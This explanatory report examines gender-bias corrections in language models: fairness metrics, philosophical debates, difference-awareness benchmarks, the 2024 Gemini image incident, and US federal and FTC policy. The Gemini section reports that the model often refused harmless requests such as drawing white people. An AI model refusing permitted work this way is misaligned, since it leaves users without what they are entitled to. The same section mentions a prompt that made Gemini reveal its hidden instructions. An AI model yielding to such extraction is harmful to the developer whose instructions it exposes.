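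This reply also weakens the case for correction. If readers don't learn about the workforce from fiction, stories full of male surgeons don't mislead them about it. If they do learn from it, an equal split will mislead them in the other direction. Supporters of an equal split therefore can't object that stereotyped stories mislead readers while denying that balanced ones do.

Defenders of balanced stories have a better argument if they separate beliefs about how many women are surgeons from beliefs about whether a woman can be one. Balanced stories might make the first kind of belief less accurate while correcting the second, and the second may matter more to a girl choosing a career. The experiments only partly support this argument. Kay and colleagues measured the first kind of belief. Vlasceanu and Amodio's hiring task came closer to measuring the second, but it used jobs that participants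 had never heard of. A chatbot can also limit the loss of accuracy in the first kind by giving the real figures whenever someone asks a factual question.

### Guessing about a real person

A guess about a real person is different, because it can be wrong and someone can resent it. Suppose a user wants help with a letter about "my surgeon, Dr Patel", without giving the surgeon's gender. If a quarter of surgeons are women, always writing "he" gives the highest accuracy, 75%, but it misgenders every woman and no men. Guessing "she" at random a quarter of the time would lower the accuracy to 62.5% and still misgender 75% of the women, along with 25% of the men.

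Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to rely on an accurate generalisation in such cases. Tamar Szabó Gendler, in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), discusses the black historian John Hope Franklin. At his own club, where most of the black people present were staff, a woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Gendler argues that people in an unequal society must either use what they know about group frequencies and risk treating individuals unjustly, or ignore it and reason less well.

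In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu argues that a belief about someone can itself wrong them, even if the statistics support it, because it treats them as something to predict rather than as a person. She holds that a belief needs more evidence to be justified when the moral stakes are higher, a view philosophers call moral encroachment.

Renée Jorgensen Bolinger makes a narrower argument in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020). She distinguishes assigning a probability to a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as settled and acting on it. Someone can think Dr Patel is 75% likely to be a man and still not write "he". Accepting the generalisation exposes an individual to the risk of a mistake, and when many people accept the same one, the mistakes repeatedly affect the same group. The argument applies well to a language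 model, since one tendency can produce the same error in millions of conversations.

Critics of moral encroachment reply that evidence alone should decide what to believe, since otherwise an uncomfortable fact would need more proof than a comfortable one. Georgi Gardiner argues in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that the troubling beliefs usually have an ordinary fault, such as ignoring other relevant evidence. If the evidence is good, the critics say the wrong lies in what a person does with the belief. Katherine Puddifoot challenges Gendler's dilemma in *Dissolving the Epistemic/Ethical Dilemma over Implicit Bias* (2017). She argues that stereotypes also distort how people interpret the evidence about an individual, so setting them aside may make a judgement more accurate.

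For pronouns, a developer doesn't need to resolve this dispute. The model can write "Dr Patel" or prompt the user for the pronoun, which takes almost no effort and misgenders nobody. The dispute matters more when guessing the user's gender has some use, as in advice on salaries or benefits. Even then, someone who thinks that only evidence matters should prefer to ask the user, because the user's answer is much better evidence than an average.

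### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

When a model decides who gets a job or a loan, the main dispute is between treating individuals alike and making results for groups more equal. Rozado calls these individual fairness and group fairness. To see how they conflict, suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a loan, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men would repay it. A tool approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, whatever their gender.

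| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved and would repay | 48 | 32 |
| Approved but would not repay | 8 | 12 |
| Total approved | 56 | 44 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 86% | 73% |

The tool's error rates are the same for both genders, yet women get more loans. If the tool ranks everyone by one score, the bank can approve 50 women and 50 men only by refusing six women who score higher than six of the men it accepts. Approved women are also more likely to repay than approved men.

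Rozado writes that when groups differ in this way, an imperfect tool can't equalise both its false positive rate (here 20%) and its precision (the last row), but it can if it approves different shares of the men and women who would repay. To bring women's precision down to 73% while still wrongly approving eight of them, the tool would have to approve about 21 of the 60 women who would repay, instead of 48. The usual form of the theorem therefore includes that share as a third rate, and an imperfect tool can't equalise all three.

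The best argument for equal treatment is that applicants shouldn't lose a loan because of how other people of their gender behave. Anyone with access to the tool can also check for equal treatment with a swap test. The weakness of equal treatment is that it takes applicants' qualifications as given. If women had fewer chances to build a credit history, or if the tool underestimates them, treating identical files identically will preserve the disadvantage.

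Aiming for more equal outcomes can correct for that, and it gives an institution a reason to look for barriers that a swap test would miss. But some individuals may lose to someone with a weaker application, even if they had no part in the original unfairness. Whether the law allows this is a separate question.

Rozado recommends hiding gender where possible and still tracking the results for each group. This makes sense even for people who prefer equal treatment, because an unexpected gap may mean that the tool is inferring gender from other clues. A gap alone doesn't prove unfairness, as the loan example shows.

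Neither principle justifies the small preference for women that Rozado found. Changing the label changed the choice, so the treatment wasn't equal. The preference is also poorly targeted for equalising outcomes, because it appeared in most of the favourable scenarios, including child custody, where women are not usually thought to be at a disadvantage.

### When identical treatment is a mistake

Sometimes the correct answer depends on the group. The US draft has applied only to men, so a model that says it applies equally to everyone is wrong. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases *difference awareness*. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and judged that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups.

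They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for a distinction between two groups and half call for the same treatment. Four sets concern facts, such as which group is over-represented in an occupation, and four concern values, such as which of two insults is more harmful. Two scores summarise the results:

*Difference awareness* = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

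*Contextual awareness* = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where none is called for)

Suppose a model gets 600 of the 1,000 "different" questions right but also draws a distinction in 300 of the 1,000 "same" questions. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/900, or 0.67. The second score matters because a model that always treated groups differently could do well on the first.

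GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias usually lowered its difference awareness. For example, a model might correctly answer that women are over-represented in an occupation, then wrongly answer that neither gender is when told to be fair.

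The scores combine questions about gender, race, religion and other characteristics, so they don't show how common the problem is for gender. They also come from multiple-choice questions, which may not predict how a model behaves in conversation.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four question sets about values. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is a simpler rule. So they had each model decide whether the case called for equal or different treatment before answering the question. Of the five prompting methods they compared, this one gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

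But the first step was often wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna called for different treatment in 97% of the questions about increasing a group's representation in an occupation and in 11% of those about cultural appropriation. The correct figure was 50% for both. In two of the four sets, giving the models the correct first step barely improved their final answers. The models had to answer with a single token, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do if they could reason first.

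Which answers count as correct is also debatable in these four sets. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black Americans, white Americans or neither among management analysts, and the answer marked correct is Black Americans. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose "neither" even if they knew the employment figures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold other values and advise users to pick the sets that suit their purpose. A low score on questions about the draft or employment figures shows that a model's answers are factually wrong, while a low score on this set may only show that its answers conflict with the policy.

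## When is a correction a political choice and not a technical fix?

A correction is mainly a technical fix when people of different politics would agree that the original output was wrong, as when a model calls a woman "he" although the text says "she". It is a political choice when informed people disagree about what the output should be, or when a company decides for its users without telling them. Some corrections are both. In February 2024, Google tried to vary the people in its AI pictures, and the software produced images of a female pope. The public argument that followed involved a factual error, a disagreement about values and a failure to tell users what the software was doing.

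### Three meanings of "political"

People call a correction political for at least three reasons. It may be *partisan*, meaning it favours a party or its supporters. It may be *contested*, meaning it settles a question on which citizens' values differ. Or it may be *imposed*, meaning someone exercises power over people who had no say.

A correction can have one of these features without the others. If a developer has its model make half of all fictional surgeons women, the choice is contested, because some people would rather match the workforce, but it need not help any political party. If users can set the proportion, the default is still contested but much less imposed. A party's campaign chatbot is openly partisan, but it imposes nothing on the volunteers who choose to use it. A company that secretly rewrites users' requests to make its pictures sharper imposes a change that hardly anyone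 would dispute.

Whether a correction counts as partisan also depends on whether one judges it by its aim or its effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts the philosopher John Rawls's argument that a government cannot have neutral procedures, aims and effects all at once, and that neutral effects are impossible because institutions inevitably tilt the social climate. Judged by effect, almost any correction would be partisan, since it will please one party's voters more than another's. Aims are a more useful test, but they are hard to observe. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intent, and a model's output alone does not reveal whether its developer had a policy on gender.

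### The case for accuracy

Some critics of diversity measures hold that restoring accuracy is neutral and departing from it is ideological. Elon Musk called Gemini, Google's chatbot, "woke" and contrasted this with seeking "maximum truth", according to BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'*. The idea has merit because anyone can look up whether a particular pope was a man, whatever they think about women priests, and such facts let people with different values check one another's work. A developer that has its model answer a factual question falsely to promote equality has taken a side, even if the cause is good.

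However, whether an output is accurate depends on what it is compared with. In 2022, OpenAI changed how its image generator, DALL-E, handled requests such as "firefighter" that specify no race or gender. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* quotes OpenAI as saying that the pictures would now "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". Women are about half of that population but a much smaller share of its firefighters. A set of pictures can match one share or the other, and no fact about firefighters determines which it should match.

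Even when people agree on what to measure accuracy against, two kinds of accuracy can conflict. For real surgeons of unknown gender, always guessing "he" makes the fewest mistakes, while guessing in proportion to the workforce gets the overall share of women right but more individuals wrong. Someone has to decide whether accuracy about individuals or about the overall share matters more. Accuracy about individuals doesn't apply to an invented surgeon, because there is no real person whose gender could be guessed wrong.

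### Values in the choice of errors

An older argument in the philosophy of science explains why facts alone cannot settle such decisions. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists make moral judgments even when they do their job perfectly. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

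The same reasoning applies to pronouns. Suppose software has to choose between writing "he" for Dr Patel, whose gender it does not know, and rewording the sentence to avoid a pronoun. Let p be the probability that Dr Patel is a man, c the harm of misgendering someone and a the cost of an awkward sentence. Writing "he" is better if its expected harm is smaller than the cost of avoiding it:

(1 − p) × c < a, which is the same as p > 1 − a/c

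If misgendering someone is four times as bad as an awkward sentence, the software should write "he" whenever p, the probability that "he" is correct, is above 75%. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold is 95%. More data about doctors can improve the estimate of p, but it doesn't measure how bad misgendering is.

Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. He replied that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Some philosophers dispute this, as Gabbrielle Johnson recounts in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, on the grounds that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. But their argument is of little use to the developer of a chatbot. The model computes a probability for each word, but the finished text has to contain one word or another, and the developer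 chooses how the software uses the probabilities to select it. Johnson makes the same point about most machine learning programs, which automate decisions and do not merely assign probabilities.

Johnson also argues, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, that nobody can cleanly separate scientific standards such as simplicity from social values. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for women and men. The single dose was simpler because the researchers had treated male metabolism as the standard case. Twenty years later, research on driving found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should.

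The Ambien case shows that an assumption can look technical and still harm one group. It is weaker evidence that scientific standards are themselves political, because the dose was wrong by an ordinary scientific standard, accuracy. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks some of Johnson's reasoning is too hasty, since engineers often have good reasons for a design that have nothing to do with morals or politics. He also considers it trivial that values had some influence on an algorithm, because somebody had to want to build it. But he agrees with her that designing one inevitably involves some moral or social judgments. They disagree about how far the argument from limited evidence can show this, and some choices may still depend on values much more than others.

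Researchers who study bias often leave their value judgments unstated. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software. They call the analysis of bias "inherently normative" because it requires deciding which behaviour is good and which is harmful. Of the papers reviewed, 16% gave only vague motivations or none, and 32% had no apparent moral motivation, often focusing on how well the software performed. Thirty papers gave the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The review predates ChatGPT, so these proportions may have changed. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state what behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Readers could then see which part of a finding they disagree with, though this would not settle any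 dispute.

### Approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues accept that complete political neutrality is impossible, because even a moderate view is a view and the people who write and rate training data have political leanings. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. They had political questions in mind, such as how much to spend on schools, but the table applies their techniques to a request for a story about a surgeon.

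| Technique | For a story about a surgeon | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to write it | The user gets nothing |
| Avoidance | Leave the surgeon's gender out | Can frustrate the user |
| Reasonable pluralism | Write one version with a woman and one with a man | Long answers |
| Output transparency | Add a note that the model chose the gender | The story may influence the reader anyway |
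| Uniform neutrality | Use the same odds whoever is asking | Ignores the user's preferences |
| Reflective neutrality | Follow the user's own outlook | May reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | Publish the share of women among the model's surgeons | Leaves the share unchanged |
| Neutrality through diversity | Let users choose between models with different defaults | Users need to know how the models differ |

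Fisher and colleagues also tested how models handle contested political questions. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers. This supports the idea that some models are closer to neutral than others, but the researchers decided which kind of answer was desirable for each question, and they used GPT-4o to classify the answers, including its own. Two people who checked a small sample agreed with the classifications only 75% of the time.

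When applied to gender, the techniques do more to avoid imposing a choice on users than to reduce disagreement about it. Users have control if the developer publishes the default and lets them change it. But most people never change a setting, so the developer still has to defend the default.

### Is it neutral to leave the output alone?

Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction is not neutral either, because it favours whichever side is already stronger. For gender in language models, this is only partly right. A developer that finds its model makes 97% of nurses women and releases it anyway has chosen to keep that figure. But inaction preserves whatever training produced, which does not always favour the more powerful group. Many recent models write a larger share of women into stories about jobs than the workforce contains, and an excess of males into stories about animals, so leaving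 them alone preserves both imbalances.

It is also unclear what "leaving the output alone" means, because there is no natural baseline to preserve. The share of women in Olmo 3's stories rose during post-training, although its developers had stated no such aim. A company that wanted to avoid interfering could try to keep the base model's proportions or accept whatever its ordinary post-training produced. Even the base model's proportions depend on which texts the company collected.

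Some choices are more political than others, even though values influence all of them. Every map leaves things out, and people can argue about what to include, but a map that puts Paris in Spain is wrong.

A deliberate change still seems to require more justification than inaction when nobody has measured the skew, because the developer cannot have chosen something it did not know about. Once the developer has measured the skew, the difference is much smaller, because it knows roughly what each course will produce and has to give a reason for either.

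### Four cases

Three questions help separate a technical fix from a political choice: whether people agree on what counts as an error, whether reasonable people dispute the target, and whether those affected can see the choice and change it.

| Case | Agreed standard of error? | Reasonable dispute about the target? | Can those affected see and change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pronoun whose meaning the sentence settles | Yes, the text | Hardly any | Often, if they can read the original |
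| The gender of a nurse in a story | No | Yes | One story, but not the default |
| The sex of a documented historical figure | Yes, the record | Hardly any | Yes, if they know the history |
| The score of a résumé | Partly | Yes | Applicants usually cannot |

In "The receptionist thanked the mechanic because she had fixed the brakes", the mechanic is a woman, so a model that translates the sentence into Italian with a male mechanic has made a mistake. The translation researchers Saunders and Byrne refer to "identifiable errors" of this kind, and Blodgett and colleagues quote them as an example of work without moral reasoning. That omission does little harm here, because readers of any outlook want a correct translation. Similarly, a summary that changes "they" to "he" misreports the text, whether or not the reader likes "they" as a pronoun for one person.

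A correction requires a value judgment if it moves errors from one group to another. Suppose a model is tested on equal numbers of women and men, and a fix cuts its error rate for women from 20% to 10% but raises it for men from 4% to 6%. Most people would accept this because total errors fall by a third. If the rate for men rose to 14% instead, the total would stay the same. The developer would then have to argue that the fix was fairer, because it could no longer claim that the model was more accurate.

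A model makes no factual error by writing a story about a female nurse, and people who know all the employment figures still disagree about how often a fictional nurse should be a man. Any default is therefore contested, including one that makes nearly every nurse a woman. The default is only mildly imposed within a single conversation, since a user who wants a male nurse can ask for one. But users cannot tell from one story how often the model writes male nurses, and they are unlikely to ask for a change if they haven't noticed a pattern. No default here is partisan in itself, but one may come to look partisan if political parties take up the issue, even if the developer changes nothing.

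A biography that calls Marie Curie "he" is wrong, whatever the developer intended. A user can ask for a play in which she is a man, but that departure from the record is the user's choice. Requests for an unnamed member of a historical group are harder, because the group may have included both men and women. A Roman senator should be a man, but many brewers in medieval England were women, so a developer that made all medieval tradespeople men for the sake of accuracy would introduce an error.

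Most people accept that a résumé should get the same score under a woman's name as under a man's, so removing a gap caused by the name alone is close to a technical fix. Some people, though, support giving an advantage to an under-represented group. People disagree much more about what a good score should reward and whether to adjust for past disadvantage. Setting the pass mark also involves Rudner's problem. An employer that lowers it from 70 to 60 will miss fewer good candidates but interview more weak ones, so it has to decide which mistake is worse.

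Johnson discusses a similar dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Several reasonable definitions of fairness conflict, and she argues that no single one suits every context. For instance, she thinks it would be misguided to label equal shares of women and men as likely to reoffend, because women commit fewer crimes overall.

Of the four, the résumé score is the one people have the least power to refuse. A reader can reject a story, but applicants rarely learn their score, let alone get to change how the software calculates it. This is a reason for outsiders to review even the parts that have an agreed standard. Johnson suggests review boards for machine learning, modelled on those that oversee research on human subjects.

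### How Google's Gemini came to draw a female pope

The best-known case of a correction that went wrong concerned images more than text, and race more than gender. In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini a tool for generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably does not want to see only one ethnicity.

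Raghavan did not describe how the tuning worked. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reports that Gemini rewrote users' requests before drawing. Peter Gostev, an AI expert, found a prompt that made Gemini reveal its instructions for generating images, and Maginative reports his observation that Gemini explicitly added different ethnicities to requests. Google declined to answer The Washington Post's (2024) questions about the problem. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, could only suggest possibilities to the newspaper, such as that the software might turn "portrait of a chef" into "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous", or generate ten pictures and prioritize those showing darker skin.

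Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, examined this kind of rewriting in DALL-E 3, which expands a short request into a longer description and draws from that. It expanded "a group of rich people" into a description that began "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures showed some diversity. It did not add "diverse" when the request lacked the words "a group of". All 20 pictures generated from the request "a successful person" showed someone who appeared to be a young white man, although the descriptions specified no gender, age or ethnicity. The rewriting left the image model's own associations unchanged and took effect only when certain words triggered it.

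Gemini applied the correction where it should not have. Users posted pictures of America's Founding Fathers as Black, a pope as a woman and a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin, as NPR reported in *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Gemini also often refused to draw white people. Conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias, and Musk helped spread the pictures. Nobody established how common the problem was. Before Google switched the feature off, a Washington Post reporter made six ordinary requests, including for an engineer and a teacher, and got pictures of white people.

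Google paused the generation of all images of people on 22 February. The next day, Raghavan gave two causes: the tuning had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become too cautious, wrongly treating harmless requests as sensitive. On 27 February, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the biased responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the feature well-intended but said Google had applied it "too bluntly" to historical figures, according to Mobile World Live.

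### Three separate problems

The first problem was factual. A user who asks for a German soldier of the 1930s wants a picture that fits the period, and Google agreed with its critics that Gemini had failed. Some of the examples were less clear. The Catholic Church bars women, but not Black men, from becoming pope, and The Washington Post notes that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. The refusals were also a mistake by Google's own standard. Raghavan wrote that users who ask for a white veterinarian or a Black teacher should get what they ask for, so a simple test that swapped the race in the prompt would have exposed the problem.

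The dispute over values concerned requests with no historical setting, so correcting those mistakes did not settle it. Fortune (2024) reported that Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said Google would continue to reflect its worldwide users in images for "open-ended prompts", such as one for a person walking a dog. Someone who wants pictures to resemble the user's own country can reject that target without making a factual mistake. Baum and Villasenor favour different targets for different requests. They want a street scene in Tokyo to reflect the people who live there, but pictures of successful people to vary in gender, ethnicity and age.

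Google's motives do not resolve this dispute. The Washington Post writes that companies typically adopt such rules in response to bad publicity, and that they cost less than filtering the training data. Sterkenburg distinguishes the reasons that motivate people from the reasons that justify their actions, using the example of a politician who votes for better elderly care because he owns nursing homes. The vote may still be right. Likewise, neither a wish to avoid bad headlines nor good intentions would show whether varied pictures are a good default. The pictures also do not show that Google meant to help a political party, although the incident quickly became partisan and US government orders later cited it.

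The remaining problem was that Gemini changed users' requests before drawing them, and users had no ordinary way to see the changes. Baum and Villasenor could read DALL-E's expanded descriptions and work out which words triggered the change, whereas Gemini's users depended on Gostev's trick. Showing the rewritten requests would not have made the pictures of soldiers accurate, but it would have let users see why they were getting them and perhaps remove the added words. Platformer's article recommended that companies be open about their models' biases and let people tailor chatbots to their own preferences.

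Later in 2024, Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again with a new image model, Imagen 3, first for paying users in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and attempts by testers to provoke failures. It also told users that they "remain in control" because they can ask for changes to any picture they do not like. The announcement does not specify what mix of people Gemini now draws when a request leaves it open, so users who correct a picture still cannot tell what default Google has chosen for everyone.

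## What do governments require of developers, and what do developers say they aim for?

US federal policy, Colorado law and the European Union's AI Act don't require any particular share of the characters in a model's stories to be women. Federal policy discourages developers from steering a model towards ideological goals without telling its users. The Colorado and EU laws mainly concern decisions about people, such as hiring, where unequal treatment may be illegal. Developers can often satisfy both the federal policy and these laws by disclosing what they changed, so the two conflict less than the public argument suggests. Developers promise fairness in general terms and publish some test results, but their main policy documents don't state what gender balance they want in fiction.

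### The federal order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (The White House, 2025). It controls which language models federal agencies may buy. Its preamble says that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

The order calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. Its description of DEI combines several different things:

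- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs"
- building in concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism" and unconscious bias
- discriminating by race or sex

People of most political views would object to a model that distorts facts about women or rejects a man for being a man. Representation is harder to judge, because making half of all fictional surgeons women is manipulation only relative to some standard, and the order doesn't set one. Its main example is the Gemini pictures of popes and Founding Fathers, which can be checked against the historical record.

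The binding part of the order is narrower than the preamble. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, to put accuracy and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

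That exception matters a great deal for gender. A story about a surgeon isn't a request for facts, so the truth-seeking principle hardly applies to it. On a plain reading, the neutrality principle would work like this:

| What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The user asks for a female surgeon | Allowed, because the user prompted it |
| The developer aims for an equal split and tells users | Probably allowed |
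| The developer aims for an equal split and hides it | A breach if the aim counts as an ideological judgment |
| Training raises the share of women by accident | Probably allowed, because nobody intended it |

The principle would also apply to a developer that secretly kept the surgeons in its model's stories male for ideological reasons, although DEI is the only dogma the order names. The case in the last row, which may describe Olmo 3, could be the most common. An agency that saw only the finished stories couldn't distinguish that case from a hidden policy.

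### What agencies have to ask vendors for

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates both principles but drops the words "such as DEI" from the second.

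Agencies must now write the principles into every new contract for a language model. Where practicable, they should also add the principles to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the executive order the vendor must pay the cost of removing the system.

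At a minimum, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which describes the product and often includes test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. A vendor that had adjusted a model to meet Colorado or EU rules might therefore have to disclose the changes when selling the model to a federal agency.

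The memorandum exempts national security systems, although Vought encourages the agencies that run them to follow it where practicable. It doesn't bind agencies that use a model under a free, open-source licence, but they should still check the model. It expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the director extends it.

The main weakness is that the agency judges whether a model complies mostly from documents that the vendor or the original developer wrote. The minimum set need not include any result on gender, so a vendor could meet it with a model card that reports only mathematics scores. Bias tests appear only in the optional set, where the memorandum's example is pairs of prompts on political topics.

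Staff reports won't fill this gap. An employee can report an output that depicts a female pope, but can't tell from a single story about a female lawyer whether the model's outputs are skewed. An agency could check by having the model write a few hundred stories. The memorandum mentions tools for comparing outputs, but it doesn't require such a test.

There is still a reasonable case for relying on vendors. They know how they trained the model, and the order told the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive. A government list of correct answers would be a much greater political intrusion than a request for documents.

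### Could a correction deceive consumers?

A second order, Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on the same day as the memorandum, covers more than government purchasing. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), it required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to explain how federal law would override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The order gave Colorado's AI law as an example.

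The FTC responded on 1 July 2026 with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Its argument is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions.

The FTC reasons that AI companies present their products as trying to give the best and most accurate answer they can, and that consumers believe this and rely on it. If a company secretly trains a model to pursue some other goal, the product in its view no longer matches the promise, and the company may have deceived its customers. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC's evidence includes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of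 Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also cites a figure that over 90% of users don't check a model's answers further.

The FTC is concerned with deliberate design, and gives the example of a company that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. A developer doesn't break the law just because its model invents a fact due to technical limits, though it might if it misled people about how often this happens.

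A company can avoid the problem by telling users that its model puts another aim ahead of accuracy. But the FTC wants the notice to be prominent and lasting, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough. Complying with a state law does not excuse an undisclosed change. The FTC (2026) adds in its announcement that a state law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, meaning that federal law overrides it without expressly saying so.

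The theory fits some corrections for gender better than others. Suppose 25% of surgeons are women, but a developer trains its model to answer 50% when users ask, in order to encourage girls. This is close to the FTC's own example, and few people would defend it. But a story about a female surgeon makes no false claim, so to apply the theory to it, the FTC would have to show that users expect fictional surgeons to match some distribution.

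If a hiring tool gives the same résumé a 7 under a woman's name and a 6 under a man's, at least one score must be wrong as a measure of the résumé, so removing the gap need not make the tool less accurate. Equalising the results for whole groups could make it less accurate. If a tool recommends 56 of 100 women and 44 of 100 men, the men's rate is 79% of the women's. A long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of disparate impact, the idea that a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful because it affects groups unequally. A developer that feared a lawsuit might change the scores until the tool recommended 50 of each. If the original scores were accurate, an employer who thought it was getting the 100 best candidates would have some reason to feel misled.

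### Objections to the FTC's proposal

In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (EPIC, 2026), a privacy advocacy group argues that the FTC has no power to override state law through a policy statement. According to EPIC, only Congress could do that, and Congress has rejected attempts to block state AI laws. EPIC also disputes the claim that companies deceive consumers by following state laws against discrimination, because a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including those state laws.

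The first objection is stronger than the second. A job applicant may well expect an employer's software to be lawful without knowing that the developer adjusted its scores. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that their AI doesn't discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, but the poll doesn't measure what people believe the software already does.

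EPIC also argues that Section 5 can apply to bias that developers leave uncorrected. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Denying someone a job because of biased software fits that description, since applicants rarely choose the software that screens them. The FTC has used its powers this way before, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over a facial recognition system that the agency found had especially harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. By EPIC's reasoning, a developer that left a known hiring gap in place could break the same law that the FTC wants to use against hidden corrections.

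*Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* (NCLC), from a group of consumer lawyers, accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. This somewhat overstates the proposal, which concerns undisclosed steering, but the FTC gave readers reason to see it that way. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in their Reuters report *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, summarised it as a warning to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses. The proposal would be clearer if it separated corrections that remove an error from those that sacrifice accuracy for another goal.

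Other critics question the promise the theory depends on. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, objects that the FTC derives a single promise for the whole industry from different companies' varied marketing. He argues that when an implied promise isn't reasonably clear from an advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence of how consumers understood it. For example, a customer who reads that a model is "safe, accurate, and secure" might expect a "safe" model to hold some things back.

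The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, also objects on free speech grounds, pointing out that AI models serve many purposes, some of which involve speech or editorial choices that the First Amendment protects. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That reply seems to fit a company's advertisements better than its choice of characters for a story.

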